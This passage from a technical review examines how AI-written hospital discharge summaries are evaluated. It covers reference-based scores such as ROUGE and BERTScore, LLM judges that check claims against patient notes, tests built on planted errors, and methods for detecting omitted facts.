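The model's summaries scored higher than the physicians' notes on every automatic measure but did worse on every rating. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of reference. The original notes varied in quality, so the team spent 200 hours improving them, then used the improved notes both to train the model and to score the results. The model had therefore learned the style of the references, while the physicians had written their notes before those references existed. The physicians' notes were also shorter and had more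 jargon, which lowers automatic scores, and contained knowledge that was not in the record.

The neurology study by Hartman, Bapat and colleagues shows how ROUGE can discourage a developer from using a safety measure. They trained a model on 6,600 admissions to a neurology unit, then added a constraint that blocked any medical term unless it or a synonym appeared in the source text. In one example, the unconstrained model left out a patient's diabetes and leaking heart valve and added low blood pressure and an altered mental state, which were not in the admission note. The constrained model made none of these errors.

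For the daily summaries that make up most of the hospital course, the constraint lowered ROUGE-1 from 46.6 to 46.4 out of 100. It also lowered the share of words that an automatic checker marked as unsupported, from 9.9% to 7.2%. ROUGE-2 for the complete hospital course fell from 14.4 to 13.8. A developer who kept only changes that raised ROUGE would have rejected the constraint.

The evidence for fewer errors is modest, because the checker was trained on news summaries and could not process whole hospital records, which averaged 81,500 words. No clinician compared the two versions. However, two physicians reviewed 25 automated hospital courses beside physician-written ones, without knowing which was which, and judged that 62% of the automated texts met the standard of care, compared with 94% of the physicians'. The constraint would not have helped the invented patient, because "apixaban"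 is in the notes, so the model could still write that the hospital had stopped it.

A low score can also accompany decent ratings. Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, had a model write German summaries for 25 patients after pancreatic surgery. The average ROUGE-1 was only 0.25, partly because only just over half of the text in the physicians' summaries appeared in the data the model received. Five clinicians and medical students rated a sample of the drafts between 3.7 and 4.0 out of 5 on four criteria. Yet an error analysis found an average of 2.84 mistakes per draft. One draft reported changes to a patient's blood pressure medication but left out that the hospital later stopped it because the patient could not tolerate it. BERTScore averaged 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it hardly distinguished one draft from another.

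### How closely the scores follow clinicians' ratings

Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same texts. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, asked ten physicians to compare GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and progress notes with summaries by human experts. They then checked which automatic scores went with the physicians' judgments. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a systematic review, lists the correlations:

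| Score | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| MEDCON | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.15 |

Van Veen and colleagues conclude that BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and penalizes short drafts, is best for judging completeness, and BERTScore and MEDCON are best for correctness. They attribute the first result to length, since a longer text has more chances to overlap with the reference. But BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-L on correctness is only 0.02, too little to justify choosing one over the other. All the values are low, and they say that human evaluation is essential. None of the three tasks involved condensing a whole hospital stay.

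Vasilev and colleagues found stronger agreement between automatic scores and expert ratings on some criteria. Six open models each summarized the records of 30 Moscow patients for radiologists about to read an abdominal scan, and 18 experts rated the 180 summaries. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.57 with relevance and 0.53 with completeness, higher than any version of ROUGE. For hallucinations, however, all six automatic scores had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.23. These are far below the highest possible correlation, which was about 0.78 because the experts marked hallucinations only as present or absent. Even a formula that combined all the scores with ratings by an LLM judge accounted for only 13% of the variation in the hallucination ratings.

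It is somewhat unclear what these scores measured. Vasilev and colleagues say that physicians wrote the references. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), from the same Moscow group, report what appear to be the same ratings in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, but write that they had no ideal summaries and could only make comparisons with the source text. If they are right, the correlations are weaker evidence about scoring against a reference.

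The largest of the recent studies, *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026), found the weakest agreement. Oncologists rated summaries of cancer patients' histories, written for meetings where specialists decide on treatment. Across four data sets, ROUGE's correlation with the overall rating ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. The lowest correlation came from a set where 91% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. When nearly all the texts are good, there are few differences in quality for a score to measure, and the remaining variation in ratings may come mostly from the raters.

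Two studies of other kinds of medical text give higher figures. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* compared scores with physicians' ratings of answers to patients, and *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) did the same for reports on cone-beam CT scans, a type of three-dimensional X-ray.

| Texts | What clinicians judged | ROUGE | BERTScore |
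|---|---|---|---|
| Records summarized for radiologists | Relevance | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Records summarized for radiologists | Hallucinations | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Cancer case summaries, four data sets | Overall quality | 0.07–0.27 | – |
| Answers to questions about rare diseases | Physicians' score | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Reports on cone-beam CT scans | Preference between reports | 0.53–0.56 (range includes BLEU) | – |

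Imaging reports are probably easier to score against a reference than discharge summaries, which can look very different even when they are good and cover the same hospital stay. Imaging reports are short and use standard phrases, so two good reports on the same scan look alike.

Clinicians' ratings can also be wrong. Yim and colleagues print an oncologist's text beside a model's summary to show how much their lengths differ. The oncologist wrote that the patient's lung cancer was in the right upper lobe, and the model put it in the left upper lobe. The same oncologist still rated the model's summary 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A low correlation between an automatic score and clinicians' ratings can therefore come from errors in either.

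### Three faults that need different remedies

**The reference can be wrong or incomplete.** A draft that improves on the reference loses points, as happened to the one that added the forgotten blood cultures. In one of Van Veen and colleagues' cases, the human expert wrongly listed a urinary tract infection and GPT-4 correctly left it out. Physicians in that study preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the human's in 19%, but a score against the human summary can't show that a draft is better than the human's.

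References that contain facts missing from the notes cause a related problem. Dua and colleagues measured separately how far each draft agreed with the physician's summary on facts the notes supported and on facts they did not. For drafts by the general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts and only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. For the medical model, the figures were 0.42 and 0.21. More than four-fifths of the facts in the physicians' summaries lacked support, so most of the wording that could raise the score described things the models could not have read. The evaluator has to correct the references or replace them with lists of facts from the notes, because a better formula would not fix this.

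**The score counts every word alike.** A mismatch on "stopped" lowers a draft's score as much as a harmless synonym would. Counting facts instead of words helps only partly, because facts also differ in importance. Yim and colleagues had experts check which of the reference's facts appeared in the models' summaries. In one data set the models covered only 44% to 46% of the facts, but oncologists rated the same summaries between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5. The oncologists evidently gave some facts much more weight than others.

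Yim and colleagues also built a score called TBFact, in which a language model breaks the summary and the reference into facts and gives half credit when the main item is right but a detail such as its date, location or negation is wrong. TBFact agreed with the oncologists' ratings clearly better than ROUGE did in one data set, slightly better in two, and much worse in the fourth, where summaries had a strict length limit. Half credit is also too generous for some errors, such as saying that apixaban, an anticoagulant, was stopped when it was continued. To score discharge summaries, the evaluator would have to decide in advance which mistakes of this kind outweigh everything else in the text.

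**The average hides rare, serious errors.** Suppose version A of a drafting tool scores 0.80 on each of 100 stays. Version B scores 0.82 on 97 stays and 0.75 on the other three, where it reverses a decision about a drug. Version B has the higher average, 0.818, but endangers three patients.

Averages of clinicians' ratings can also hide serious errors. In the handoff study by Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, the model's notes averaged 4.06 for patient safety on a scale where 5 means no identified risk. But in 8.7% of the 150 ratings, a physician judged that missing information could cause a safety event of the second most serious level, and in 7.3% that faulty logic could. The physicians' own notes received no ratings at that level for either problem, and neither kind of note received any at the life-threatening level. An evaluator should therefore report the number of serious errors beside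 the average and read the worst drafts, whatever the score.

### What the scores are good for

Automatic scores cost almost nothing to run, and the same software always gives the same result on the same texts. Clinicians' reviews are slow. The handoff study needed more than 200 hours of expert time to prepare 1,600 records and review 100 notes, and its authors doubt that the method can scale. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* used ROUGE because not enough clinicians were available to rate the summaries. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* defends BLEU and ROUGE-L as quick stand-ins for clinicians' preferences and for completeness, but leaves safety and correctness to experts. Competitions still rely on such scores. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) lists the leading teams in its clinical summary task by BERTScore, with an LLM judge's ratings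 alongside.

Scores against a reference are easiest to defend as a way to catch regressions, where a change makes a working system worse. A hospital can keep a fixed set of stays and references, rerun the scores after every change to the model or prompt, and investigate any large drop. If an update cuts the drafts to half their length, leaves out a section or feeds the system notes from the wrong patient, ROUGE will probably fall sharply. Faults in the references matter less here because they are the same before and after the change.

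Small or rare regressions are harder to catch. Suppose an update stops the system from reading laboratory notes, so it no longer mentions pending cultures. In the invented case, the omission lowers the score from 1 to 0.78. If one patient in 20 has pending cultures, the average over all patients falls by only 0.011, which a hospital could easily mistake for random variation. Scoring those patients separately would make the drop visible.

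The defense is much weaker when the systems write in different styles. A model trained on a hospital's own summaries will gain points by reproducing their phrases, while a more accurate model that uses its own words may score lower. The defense also fails when all the candidates are good, as in Yim and colleagues' set with 91% high ratings, and when a developer uses the score to decide whether a draft is safe.

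Before relying on any score, a hospital can test it by making two altered copies of each of a few dozen good summaries. One copy contains a dangerous change, such as a reversed drug decision or a tenfold dose, and the other is reworded without changing the meaning. A useful score should fall much more for the dangerous copy. For the invented patient, ROUGE-1 falls by 0.07 for the reversed drug decision but by 0.79 for the correct paraphrase.

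## Checking each statement against the notes

An evaluator can find a false statement by checking the draft against the patient's notes, without a reference summary. If a draft for the invented patient ends with "Blood cultures negative", note N3 ("Blood cultures sent, results pending") shows the mistake. Clinicians can compare drafts with notes by hand and count the errors, but a careful check takes hours per patient, so researchers have tried to automate it.

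### Comparing medical terms in three texts

In an early attempt in 2021, Shing and colleagues used a program to pick out the medical terms in the source notes, the reference summary and the system's summary, then measured how the three sets overlapped. They called a summary faithful if it contained only information from the notes. Under this definition, even a true addition is unfaithful, because a clinician cannot trace it to the notes.

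Faithfulness alone is a poor target. The first three sentences of the notes are always faithful, but they rarely make a useful summary. Shing and colleagues therefore kept the reference in their measures:

- Faithfulness-adjusted precision = terms in all three texts ÷ terms in the system's summary
- Faithfulness-adjusted recall = terms in all three texts ÷ terms in both the notes and the reference
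- Incorrect hallucination rate = terms that appear only in the system's summary ÷ terms in the system's summary

Suppose a draft for the invented patient reads "Treated for pneumonia. Started apixaban. Has diabetes." Two of its three terms, pneumonia and apixaban, are also in both the notes and the reference, so precision is 0.67. The notes and the reference share four terms, and the draft includes two of them, so recall is 0.5. Diabetes appears only in the draft, so the incorrect hallucination rate is 0.33.

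The recall formula excludes anything that no system could have found in the notes. In one of Shing and colleagues' examples, the clinician listed stable angina, a type of chest pain, but no earlier note mentioned it. Omitting the angina therefore did not lower a system's recall.

They combined precision (P) and recall (R) into a score called F3, which treats recall as three times as important:

F3 = 10 × P × R ÷ (9 × P + R)

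An ordinary extractor could beat the oracle extract on the brief hospital course because of this weighting and because the oracle sentences were chosen by ROUGE-L. The last column shows the ordinary F1.

| | Precision | Recall | F3 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor | 0.153 | 0.697 | 0.514 | 0.25 |
| Oracle extract | 0.447 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.48 |

F3 hardly penalizes the extractor for its many irrelevant terms, so a summary that is much too long to use can still get a high F3.

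Matching terms can reveal a disease, drug or test that is in the summary but not in the notes. It can't reveal the altered kidney test result, a baseline creatinine of 1.5 instead of 1.3, because both texts mention the test and the program doesn't compare values. If a doctor later measured 1.6, the rise would appear to be 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the kidneys would seem hardly worse than usual.

The adjusted precision also counts true statements as faults if the reference lacks them. Dua and colleagues found that the notes supported 6,814 of the facts in Llama-3.3-70B's drafts, but 52% of those facts were not in the physicians' summaries. The share was 64% for Med42, a medical model. Newer methods avoid this problem by leaving out the reference and checking whole statements instead of terms.

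### Checking one claim at a time

Most current systems work in three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims. "Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation" becomes "The patient started apixaban", "The patient had new atrial fibrillation" and "The apixaban was for the atrial fibrillation".
2. A search program finds the passages in the notes that are most relevant to each claim.
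3. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess another model's text, reads the claim with those passages and gives a verdict.

| Claim in a draft | Most relevant note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient started apixaban | N1, "Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation" | Supported |
| The blood cultures were negative | N3, "Blood cultures sent, results pending" | Contradicted |
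| The patient has diabetes | None | Not mentioned |

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) uses these three verdicts to check claims against discharge notes. A clinician should correct a claim that the notes contradict. A claim that the notes don't mention may be invented, or it may be something the clinician learned at the bedside and wants to keep.

Each step can introduce errors. Chung and colleagues describe a sentence that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then the conditions they had ruled out. The splitting model turned part of it into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) treats splitting as a core part of checking clinical notes.

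The search step matters because judges do better with short evidence. In a 2024 thesis, Adams compared 42 versions of automatic faithfulness scores with experts' judgments of hospital-course summaries. The scores followed the experts more consistently when each summary sentence came with a short selection of source text. But if the search misses the only note that supports a true claim, the judge may reject the claim. To make verdicts easier to audit, Dua and colleagues required their judge to copy the exact passage that supported each claim.

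### VeriFact

VeriFact, by Chung and colleagues, is the best-known system of this kind for discharge summaries. It uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to split both the summary and the patient's notes into statements. For each statement in the summary, VeriFact retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes, and the same model marks the summary statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed.

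The researchers tested it on their 13,290 hand-labeled statements from 100 MIMIC-III patients, using the majority label as the standard. In 478 cases all three clinicians disagreed, so additional physicians decided the label. Some statements were single claims and others were whole sentences. The table gives the results for model-written summaries.

| Type of statement | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the standard |
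|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favors VeriFact. They scored it against the clinicians' majority vote, and scored clinicians against individual colleagues. The majority vote is easier to agree with because it removes individual slips. A fairer test would score each clinician against the majority of the others. The VeriFact figures also come from the best of many settings that the researchers tried on the same statements.

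High agreement may also mean only that the checker recognizes true statements. In the paper's example, VeriFact marked 27 of a summary's 30 claims as Supported. If clinicians agreed with those verdicts, a program that marked every claim as Supported would be right on 90% of them but would find none of the errors.

The clinicians' labels are least reliable for unsupported claims. When at least one clinician marked a model-written claim Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time, about as often as for human-written summaries. A two-to-one split among three clinicians gives 33% agreement, because one of the three possible pairs matches. Most of these claims therefore probably split the clinicians two to one, so a single vote decided the label.

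VeriFact was also poor at separating Not Supported from Not Addressed, perhaps partly because of how the labels are defined. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the updated data set, defines Not Supported to include both contradictions and claims that are only partly right. Merging the two negative labels raised agreement on human-written summaries by 10 to 15 points, to about 79%. The researchers warn that VeriFact may also be less accurate after a clinician edits a draft and adds information missing from the notes.

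### Testing judges on planted errors

Planting errors in correct text avoids disputed labels, because the evaluator knows where each error is. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,848 medical texts, each with one error or none. The errors concern the diagnosis, the next step in care, the treatment, the choice of drug or the organism behind an infection. For 3,360 texts, annotators started from medical exam questions and wrote a right or wrong answer into the case description. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students planted errors in half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

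The best model at spotting whether a text had an error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 70% of the time. Two doctors who judged part of the test set were right 80% and 72% of the time. The published figures also allow a calculation of how often each model flagged sound texts:

| Model | Texts with an error that it flagged | Sound texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 22% |
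| o1-preview | 95% | 62% |

The second model, o1-preview, found nearly every error but wrongly reported errors in most of the correct texts. Both models date from 2024, and the best current models are much stronger.

MEDEC differs from a discharge-summary check because the judge sees only the text, with no patient record to compare it with. If a draft named warfarin instead of apixaban, the judge would have no basis for marking an error, because doctors prescribe both drugs for atrial fibrillation. MEDEC therefore tests whether a model detects statements that are medically wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the text.

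Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, reran 300 of the MEDEC texts with a judge from OpenAI's GPT family. At a setting that flagged 10% of the correct texts, the judge caught 51.3% of the errors. They allowed it no extra reasoning, to match the cost and speed limits of everyday use, so such a model can probably do better.

The same test shows how easily a developer can make a judge look better. When the researchers also asked the judge to check whether the text was complete, it caught 96.8% of the errors, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the sound texts, up from 52.8%. At an equal false-alarm rate, the judge caught the same share of errors with either prompt. The new prompt had only made it more likely to flag a text, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

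The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous false statement, and the judge catches 51.3% of them while flagging 10% of the sound drafts. It flags 26 of the dangerous drafts and 95 of the sound ones, so about four in five flags are false alarms. It misses the other 24 dangerous drafts.

Judges do better when they can compare a text with its source. Fox and colleagues also planted errors in notes of medical consultations and gave the judges the transcripts. When a note contained an added or altered statement, eight versions of the judge scored it below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same judges did little better than guessing on omissions.

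### Results on discharge summaries

Two studies from 2026 tested checkers on discharge summaries. In one, *CuraView*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in summaries from the Discharge Me! data, such as an aspirin dose of 325 mg instead of 81 mg. Their system links each patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and dates in a graph, then retrieves the relevant part for each sentence of the summary. A model grades the sentence as explicitly supported, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted. A statement that a patient has diabetes would be indirectly supported if the record showed long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, but no diagnosis. The indirect grade keeps a strict checker from rejecting every reasonable inference.

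On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the system found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it flagged as contradictions were correctly flagged. An automated program inserted the errors in both the training and the test data, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that program. Errors that a drafting tool makes itself may be harder to detect.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, looked for errors of that kind in summaries by Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5-mini rated the support for each sentence five times, and the system flagged sentences with a low average rating. The researchers used earlier documents to set the cutoff so that, on average, no more than 15% of new documents would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. GPT-5, a larger model, supplied the labels.

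| | Hospital courses (MIMIC) | Discharge summaries (private records) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Sentences flagged | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| Unsupported sentences caught | 85.7% | 94.9% |
| Flags that were correct (calculated) | about 39% | about 36% |
| Documents with a missed unsupported sentence | 12.5% | 12.8% |

These rates are good enough to direct a clinician's attention, although more than half of the flags are false alarms. A clinician still needs to check each document, because about one in eight contains an unsupported sentence that was not flagged.

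The results depend heavily on which model is the judge. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run inside a hospital, met the same target only by flagging every sentence of the hospital courses. A hospital that can't send records to an outside company would need a stronger local model.

The labels are also not fully independent, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may make the same mistakes. When Bedi and colleagues simulated labeling errors that matched the judge's own, the share of private discharge summaries with a missed sentence rose to 27%. Clinicians' labels give some reassurance, since the system flagged 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences that two clinicians identified in 46 documents. However, none of those documents came from the private discharge summaries, the hardest set.

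A flag helps only if the clinician acts on it. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates with and without flags.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

Judges can agree with clinicians about a summary's overall quality and still be unreliable on individual errors. *Artificial Authority* describes a study in which a judge's ratings of summaries of patient records agreed closely with clinicians' ratings (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The judge took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. But when Borisov and colleagues tested six open models on finding hallucinations, the models' consistency with radiologists was only 0.37 to 0.55. The models missed real errors and reported ones that did not exist, and more detailed instructions did not reliably help.

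*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports similar results from another medical task, in which a model checked answers against treatment guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of the claims the model rejected were real errors, and two independent checkers agreed only moderately. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to deciding whether a retrieved passage applies to the same kind of patient. A discharge-summary judge has to decide whether a note still applies on the day of discharge, which may be just as hard.

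*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a judge may approve errors that its own model family tends to make. In VeriFact, the same model wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged those statements. A hospital can lower this risk by using a judge from a different developer and having clinicians check a sample of the statements it approves as well as those it flags.

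### When every claim passes and the summary still misleads

A claim can match the notes and still be false. Suppose an admission note records a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, and later notes copy it. A judge finds several matching passages and marks the allergy as supported. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't catch this error. Dates could help a judge prefer a later correction, but VeriFact did no better with evidence in date order than in order of relevance. The researchers suspect the judge made little use of timing.

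A true statement can also mislead because of where it appears in the draft. If a draft lists "Blood cultures sent" under the heading "Completed tests", a family doctor will assume that the result is back. A splitting program that drops the heading produces the claim "The hospital sent blood cultures", which N3 supports. The judge can see the problem only if the claim includes the heading.

Claims about causes are even harder to check, because a draft can join two supported facts with a link that nobody recorded. Suppose a draft says "Developed atrial fibrillation because of pneumonia." Notes N1 and N2 support both conditions, but neither connects them. The family doctor might conclude that the atrial fibrillation would pass with the infection, and stop the apixaban once the pneumonia cleared. If the splitting program produces only "The patient had atrial fibrillation" and "The patient had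 pneumonia", both claims pass and the invented cause is never checked.

VeriFact caught the false reason for a patient's breathing tube because the claim still included that reason. Checking whole sentences keeps such links between facts, but a sentence with several facts then gets a single verdict, even if only one of them is wrong. A hospital can use sentences with "because of", "despite" and "after" to test whether the program that splits its summaries into claims makes each link a separate claim.

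## Finding what a summary leaves out

A draft summary for the invented patient reads, "Treated for pneumonia. Started apixaban for new atrial fibrillation." Both sentences are true, so the draft would pass a check of every claim against the notes. But nothing in it would lead a checker to read note N3, which shows that the blood culture results are still pending.

To find the missing cultures, a checker has to start from the notes and decide whether the information in each sentence belongs in the summary (salience) and whether the summary already contains it, perhaps in other words (coverage). Checking coverage alone is not enough. The draft leaves out both N3 and N4 ("Patient resting comfortably, no acute distress"), but only the absence of N3 is an omission, because N4 doesn't belong in the summary.

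Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 machine-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

### Notes with a known gap

The most detailed test of whether LLM judges can find omissions comes from Fox and colleagues. Fox works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the study recommends a method that the company designed. The study uses notes of medical consultations, not discharge summaries. The notes are much shorter than a hospital record, and the source for each is a transcript of one conversation. Most of the conversations were simulated.

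The test needed notes that were certain to be missing a particular fact. Evaluators commonly use clinicians' notes from public collections, which pair them with consultation transcripts, as the answer key. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. It found at least one discrepancy in every note that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient's condition. The 53 British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the 45 American notes averaged 7.1. Missing facts were the most common kind. Another kind was stating a doctor's guess as fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

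The 100% figure is partly due to a strict auditor, and the British notes are short case summaries by design. Even so, notes with this many gaps can't be used as the reference for finding omissions.

The researchers therefore built their own answer key. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. On consultations for which people had already written such lists, it recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers then repaired the notes to match the lists and deleted one fact at a time. Deleting a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

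The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a correct note and a copy containing one planted error. The copy is missing a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main tests used 495 of the 500 pairs.

### What ordinary judges catch

Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. In half the designs, the judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and in the other half it also checked whether the note was complete. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

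When the flaw was an added or altered statement, these designs scored the flawed note below its correct twin in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, counting ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. These figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, where there is no correct twin to compare with. On single notes, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. One yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones.

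The researchers' explanation is that an added statement gives the judge some text to look up in the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing to look up. They tested it by trying remedies that change only how the judge is asked:

- Asking about completeness, using scores and asking eight times raised the result on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63 in total, without making any design usable on single notes.
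- The judge in the company's own product had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, with false alarms at 12.1% either way.
- A program that rewrites prompts automatically and keeps the better versions found one that gained 5.2 points on the consultations used to choose it. On new consultations it was 2.3 points worse than the original.

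Letting a plain judge reason at length before answering raised its result on a smaller set of omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The gap between its results on omissions and on false statements did not close, because it also got better at finding false statements.

### Listing the facts before checking the note

The approach that worked checks for each important fact separately instead of asking "Is anything missing?" A model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to omit them. A judge then looks for each fact in the note, and the system flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

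| Checker | Omissions scored below the correct note | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs (scores) | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, one check per fact | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list and checks in a single call | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single-call version uses a prompt from the prompt-rewriting program that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each. This prompt did poorly when the judge had no room to reason, but became useful once it did. It costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the version with separate steps. However, it returns only a score, with any score below 10 counted as a flag, while the version with separate steps names the missing fact.

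The list accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on the smaller set rose from 0.57 to 0.63, while separate verdicts on each fact reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts can hide a missing fact, because a note that lacks one fact out of 38 still covers 97% of the list, and complete notes averaged 95%. At the same false-alarm rate, the rule about critical facts found 2.7 times as many omissions as an average did.

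At these rates, both versions miss most omissions. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the version with separate steps would catch about 25 of them, miss 75, and wrongly flag 24 complete notes. The single call would catch 37, miss 63, and wrongly flag 56 complete notes.

Both versions also almost never flag a missing fact when it still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the first version flagged none and the second flagged four. The equivalent in a discharge summary would be an allergy list that omits penicillin, while the hospital course mentions in passing that the doctors avoided it because of an allergy. A doctor who read only the list would not know about the allergy.

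The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. On 261 notes written by commercial products, the two versions flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong, although that review may have missed some omissions. With a new threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. No clinician from outside the study has labeled the planted omissions, so the evidence that they are clinically important comes mainly from the researchers' own grading.

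The method should work well for the invented patient. The grading rules treat an error as critical if it removes a safety net or a trigger for follow-up, so omitting a pending blood culture would count. The check for that fact would fail, and the flag would show what was missing. A full hospital record is harder because notes from different days conflict. A list of facts drawn from all of them could include "Continue antibiotics for pneumonia" even though the treatment had ended, and the system would then report an omission in a correct summary.

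### Weighting facts by their effect on the diagnosis

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of listing facts to find omissions. It examined the patient-history section of consultation notes, which doctors use to list possible diagnoses. GPT-4 listed the facts in the doctor-patient conversation, marked those missing from the note, and produced up to ten possible diagnoses. It then judged how much each fact mattered to those diagnoses. The penalty for a missing fact is 1 point if the fact is critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise.

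A second rule gives more weight to a fact that is the only evidence of its kind. If four facts point to the same bodily process behind a diagnosis, each gets a weight of 1/4, because a doctor could still reach the conclusion without one of them. If only one fact points to the process, it gets 1. Each missing fact counts at the higher of the weights from the two rules, and the note's score is the sum of these weights.

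In one example, the note for a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness leaves out five facts. The penalty is 1 point for omitting her low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, and 0.5 for omitting her slightly reduced heart function. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing trouble add 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread. The weight of an omission therefore has to depend on the case.

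Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. They saw some of GPT-4's answers and corrected those they disagreed with, which probably raised the agreement. For summaries by GPT-4, the omission score did not correlate significantly with ROUGE or BERTScore, so neither could replace it.

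How much a fact helps with diagnosis is a poor measure of its importance at the end of a hospital stay, when the doctors usually know what was wrong. A pending blood culture neither supports nor rules out pneumonia, so this method might give it 0.1 points, the same as the cheeseburgers. But the family doctor needs to know about it because somebody has to act on the result. To use the method on discharge summaries, an evaluator would have to ask a model what the next clinician would do differently without each fact.

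### Rating every sentence, with a statistical guarantee

CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues that also flags unsupported sentences, has a judge rate every sentence in the source five times for importance and five times for coverage. The system averages the importance ratings, counting "essential" as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0. It also averages the coverage ratings and subtracts the result from 1, so a high number means the summary lacks the content. A clinician sees the sentence only if both numbers reach their thresholds.

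In one calibration on hospital courses, the thresholds were 0.30 for importance and 0.05 for missing content. With invented ratings, the draft without the cultures would give:

| Note | Importance | Missing content | Shown to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1, apixaban started | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| N2, antibiotics for pneumonia | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| N3, cultures pending | 0.8 | 1.0 | Yes |
| N4, resting comfortably | 0 | 1.0 | No |

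The system finds the cultures, but it also shows N2 because one of the five ratings was "partly covered". With thresholds this low, three ratings of "relevant" and one of "partly covered" are enough for the system to show a sentence to the clinician.

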